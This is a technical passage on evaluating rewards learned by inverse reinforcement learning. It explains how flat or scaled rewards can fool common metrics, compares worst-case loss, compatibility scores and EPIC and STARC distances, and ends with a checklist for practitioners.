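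Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues used this score for their grid-world experiment, where it fell to 0.043 with 20 demonstrators who each knew one portal. A reward can score this low without being flat. With their normalisation, a reward spread evenly over any 24 of the 2,000 state-action pairs scores at most 0.042, even if the pairs are drawn at random. The reward their program found is probably much better than a random one, because the program also maximises the demonstrators' lead over a baseline policy. Reporting the size of that lead would have been useful, since it is zero for a constant reward.

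Kim, Zhang and colleagues scored their linear program by the distance between the optimal occupancy measures under the learned and true rewards. With the zero reward, this distance depends on how the planner breaks ties. In the two rooms, the distance is 0 if the planner happens to return the expert's policy, 1 if it returns one that goes back and forth, and 2, the maximum, if it returns one that stays in A. The distance can also be large between policies that do equally well. For example, if "run" and "move" both lead from A to B, a policy that runs is at a distance of 1 from one that moves.

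The win rate that Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues used in their language-model test does better, because it exposes a constant reward with a score of 0.5 if ties count as half a win. If the program counts "at least as high" as a win, the constant reward scores 1. They avoided suboptimality in that test because it depends on the scale of the reward and would have required training another policy, whose errors could blur the result.

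However, a win rate ignores the size of the difference, so a reward that scores every correct answer just a billionth higher than the incorrect one has a perfect win rate. It also covers only the pairs in the test. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object to test sets in general because optimising a reward changes the behaviour, and the reward may be wrong about the new behaviour even if it was right about the test cases.

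### The worst policy that the reward allows

A stricter test uses the true reward and assumes the worst about ties. Take all policies that are optimal under the learned reward, find the one with the lowest return under the true reward, and subtract its return from the best achievable one:

loss = max over all π of J(π) − min over π optimal under the learned reward of J(π),

where J is the normalised return under the true reward.

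Suppose the true reward is x = −1, y = 1. The expert's normalised return is then 0. The zero reward also allows staying in A, which has a true return of −1, so its loss is 1. No reward can have a higher loss, because the zero reward allows every policy, including the worst one. The reversed reward, x = 1, y = −1, also has a loss of 1.

The test takes little compute when the environment is small and known. One linear program computes the best return under the learned reward, and a second minimises the true return over all occupancy measures that achieve that best return.

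A reward with a unique optimal policy can still cause trouble. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, point out that planners usually return a policy within some ε of the best, and under some rewards this could be any policy at all. If x = 0 and y = 0.01, only the expert's behaviour is optimal, but staying in A falls short by just 0.005. The test should therefore include every policy within ε of the best, where ε is the error of the planner that will use the reward. For a learned reward with one number per room and y > x, the loss becomes

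min(1, 2ε/(y − x)).

With ε = 0.01, it is 0.01 for the largest-margin reward and 1 for x = 0, y = 0.01. This is a better argument for a large margin than the idea that the expert's true preferences are strong.

Lazzati and colleagues also give a condition that doesn't involve the true reward. If every near-optimal policy under the learned reward has an occupancy measure close to the expert's, then all these policies do nearly as well as the expert under any bounded true reward.

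When the expert always takes the same action in each state, another linear program can check this. It finds the near-optimal policy that spends the largest share of its time on state-action pairs the expert never uses. If this share is m and the true reward lies between −1 and 1, the loss relative to the expert is at most 2m/(1 − γ). In the two rooms, m is 1 under the zero reward. The check can raise false alarms, since an agent that runs through the door instead of walking also counts as deviating.

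Requiring the learned reward to give every policy roughly its true return is too strict, because Lazzati and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee this from demonstrations, even with perfect knowledge of the environment and the expert's policy. In the two-room example, x = y = 1 and x = y = −1 both explain the expert. Every policy's return is 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second, so any single estimate of that return is wrong by at least 1 in one of the two cases.

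### Scoring rewards by degree

The feasible set only divides rewards into those that fit the expert's behavior and those that don't. Lazzati and colleagues instead score each reward by its (non)compatibility, where lower is better. For an optimal expert, this score is how suboptimal the expert's behavior would be under that reward. In their example, someone chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. A reward function that assigns 0.99 to the muffin, 1 to the cake and 0 to the soup scores 0.01, while one that assigns them 0, 1 and 0 scores 1. The feasible set excludes both, although the first comes much closer to explaining the choice.

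The main advantage of a graded score is that one odd observation can't change it much. Suppose an expert makes a single decision in one of S equally likely states, and the reward in every state is θ for the first action and 0 for the second. Every θ from 0 to 1 is feasible if the expert always takes the first action, but only θ = 0, the zero reward, is feasible if it takes the second action in even one state. The observer has to see the expert in every state to know which case applies. The graded score of θ = 1 is 0 in the former case and 1/S in the latter, a small difference when S is large.

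The CATY-IRL algorithm, from the same paper, uses this to classify one reward at a time. It estimates the expert's return from recordings and the best possible return from exploration, and accepts the reward if the two differ by less than a threshold. In environments that are linear in a known set of features, the amount of data it needs depends on the number of features, not the number of states.

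The graded score doesn't help with flat rewards, since the zero reward still scores 0. It also depends on scale. Multiplying the rewards of 0, 1 and 0 by 0.01 brings their score down to 0.01, the same as for the reward that nearly explains the muffin. Lazzati and colleagues discuss three variants, which treat these cases differently:

| Score | Zero reward | Reward multiplied by α > 0 |
|---|---|---|
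| Expert's suboptimality | 0, a perfect score | Score multiplied by α |
| Distance of the suboptimality from a known range [L, U] | L | Suboptimality may enter or leave the range |
| Expert's return divided by the best return | Undefined | No change |
| Suboptimality with an entropy bonus | Above 0 unless the expert acts uniformly at random | Changes, but not in proportion |

The ratio applies only to non-negative rewards, and any constant positive reward scores a perfect 1. Adding a constant also raises the score of bad rewards. With x = 1 and y = 0, the expert in the two rooms earns half of what staying in A earns, but with x = 1 and y = 0.9 it earns 95%. The entropy version penalises flat rewards, but only because it relies on the entropy model of behaviour.

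If the observer knows that the demonstrator's suboptimality is at least L, any threshold below L excludes flat rewards. But knowing L doesn't reveal what the demonstrator should have done instead. The dawdler, who waits in A for one step before moving to B, loses a quarter of the difference in reward between the rooms, whichever is better. If the observer knows that this loss is at least 0.05, the rooms' rewards must differ by at least 0.2. The remaining rewards form two separate groups, one where B is better and the dawdler should have left sooner, and one where A is better and it should have stayed.

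When the observer has only recordings and some actions' effects are unknown, Lazzati and colleagues compute a reward's best and worst scores over all environments consistent with the data. For an optimal expert, the zero reward scores 0 on both, while an informative reward may have a poor worst score because nobody tried some action. A positive threshold on the worst score allows for this. In the three-step example with a penalty of 0.2 for walking through the door, the conservative set excluded the true reward. Its worst score is 0.2, so a threshold of 0.2 readmits it.

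### Distances that ignore shaping and scale

An experimenter who knows the true reward can measure how far the learned reward is from it, but Skalse and colleagues explain why measuring this distance entry by entry is misleading. Multiplying a reward by 100 moves it far from the original without changing how it ranks policies, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank policies in opposite orders. Shaping, which changes only the value part, causes similar problems. Two kinds of distance remove differences in scale and shaping before comparing rewards.

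EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2020, doesn't require knowledge of where actions lead. The user chooses a distribution over states and one over actions. EPIC then replaces each reward R(s,a,s′) by

R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)],

where S, S′ and A are independent random draws from these distributions. This cancels any shaping. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two transformed rewards, so it runs from 0 for perfect agreement to 1 for exact opposites. For a constant reward c, the formula gives c + γc − c − γc = 0 everywhere. The correlation with something that never varies is undefined, so EPIC has no score for a constant reward unless the programmer adds one.

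A STARC distance removes shaping from each reward, divides what remains by its size, and then measures the distance between the results. Computing it requires the environment's transition probabilities. One way to remove the shaping is to pick any policy and subtract its value function, which turns each reward into the advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s). If that policy is the expert's, STARC compares the action gaps and ignores the value part.

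This step reduces a flat reward to zero. Skalse and colleagues explicitly leave it at zero instead of dividing by zero. If the same norm (a measure of size) is used for the division and the distance, every flat reward is at a distance of exactly 1 from every reward that isn't flat. Rewards that rank all policies the same way are at a distance of 0 from each other, and exact opposites are at a distance of 2.

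The following table compares five learned rewards with the true reward x = −1, y = 1. EPIC uses uniform distributions, and "stay" and "move" have swapped effects in the second building.

| Learned reward | EPIC | STARC, first building | STARC, second building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero or constant | Undefined | 1 | 1 |
| Disguised flat reward with V(A) = 0, V(B) = 1 | 0.38 | 1 | 0 |
| Its negative | 0.92 | 1 | 2 |
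| −1 for each deviation from the expert, else 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 2 |
| True reward divided by 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

EPIC distances don't show that the disguised flat rewards are flat, because these rewards are flat only in the first building and EPIC is calculated without information about the building. STARC distances do show it, but they hold for one environment only. The reward that merely restates the expert's policy gets the best possible STARC score in the first building and the worst possible in the second. A researcher who cares about transfer should therefore compute STARC distances in the new environment too.

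Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance between two rewards gives upper and lower bounds on how much return an agent can lose by optimising one reward when the other is the true one. They report that EPIC gives neither bound under their definition of this loss, although EPIC's inventors proved a bound for optimal policies.

Dividing by size hides how small a reward is, as the last row shows. A reward a thousand times too small has a distance of 0, even though a planner with limited precision may fail on it. If a solver returns rounding errors instead of an exact zero, the division scales them up to full size, and the distance could be anything from 0 to 2. The size before division is therefore worth reporting separately.

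### Testing without the true reward

Outside benchmarks, nobody knows the true reward, so the evidence has to come from observations the method didn't use. Agreement between rewards learned from two halves of the data doesn't show that they are informative, because two flat rewards also agree perfectly.

People's comparisons of recordings can test a reward if some of them are kept out of the fitting. The score should be a win rate that counts ties as half, without the slack that lets the zero reward pass. With 200 independent comparisons, random guessing gives a win rate between about 0.43 and 0.57 in 95% of cases, so a result of 0.55 could easily be chance. Recordings should also be long enough that a value part can't win comparisons through a recording's final state.

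One can also hold back some of the states the expert visited and check whether the expert's action there has a positive gap under the learned reward. For instance, a method might be given only the expert's move out of A. With one number per room, the largest-margin reward is x = −1 for A and y = 1 for B. Staying in B then has a gap of 1 over leaving, so this reward correctly predicts that the expert stays there. A reward of −1 for staying in A and 0 for everything else explains the same data, but the gap between staying in B and leaving is zero. However, a positive gap is of little use if it is small relative to the planner's error.

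Neither check shows that the reward will work elsewhere. Testing that requires planning with the reward in a changed environment, then either comparing the resulting behaviour with what the expert does there or asking a person whether it is acceptable. The change should make copying the expert's old actions fail, as the swapped actions do in the second building. Skalse and colleagues note that optimising a learned reward to evaluate it takes a lot of computation, and that a poor result may come from the planner rather than the reward. A good result may also be luck if the reward leaves ties, so it helps to examine several near-optimal policies.

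### A procedure for practitioners

1. Work out the zero reward's score on every measure you plan to use, and report it beside your own result.
2. Compute the best and worst achievable returns under the learned reward. If the difference is no larger than the planner's error, the reward is flat for practical purposes and you need a different selection rule or more data.
3. Among the policies within the planner's error of the best, find the one that spends the most time on actions the expert never takes. Look at what it does, since the deviation may be harmless.
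4. Check the action gaps in held-out states and, if people have compared recordings, the win rate on held-out comparisons.
5. If the reward is meant for use elsewhere, plan with it in at least one environment where copying the expert would fail, and repeat step 3 there with the expert's behaviour in that environment, if you can observe it.
6. On a benchmark with a known true reward, also report the true loss of the worst near-optimal policy, in the original environment and in the changed one.
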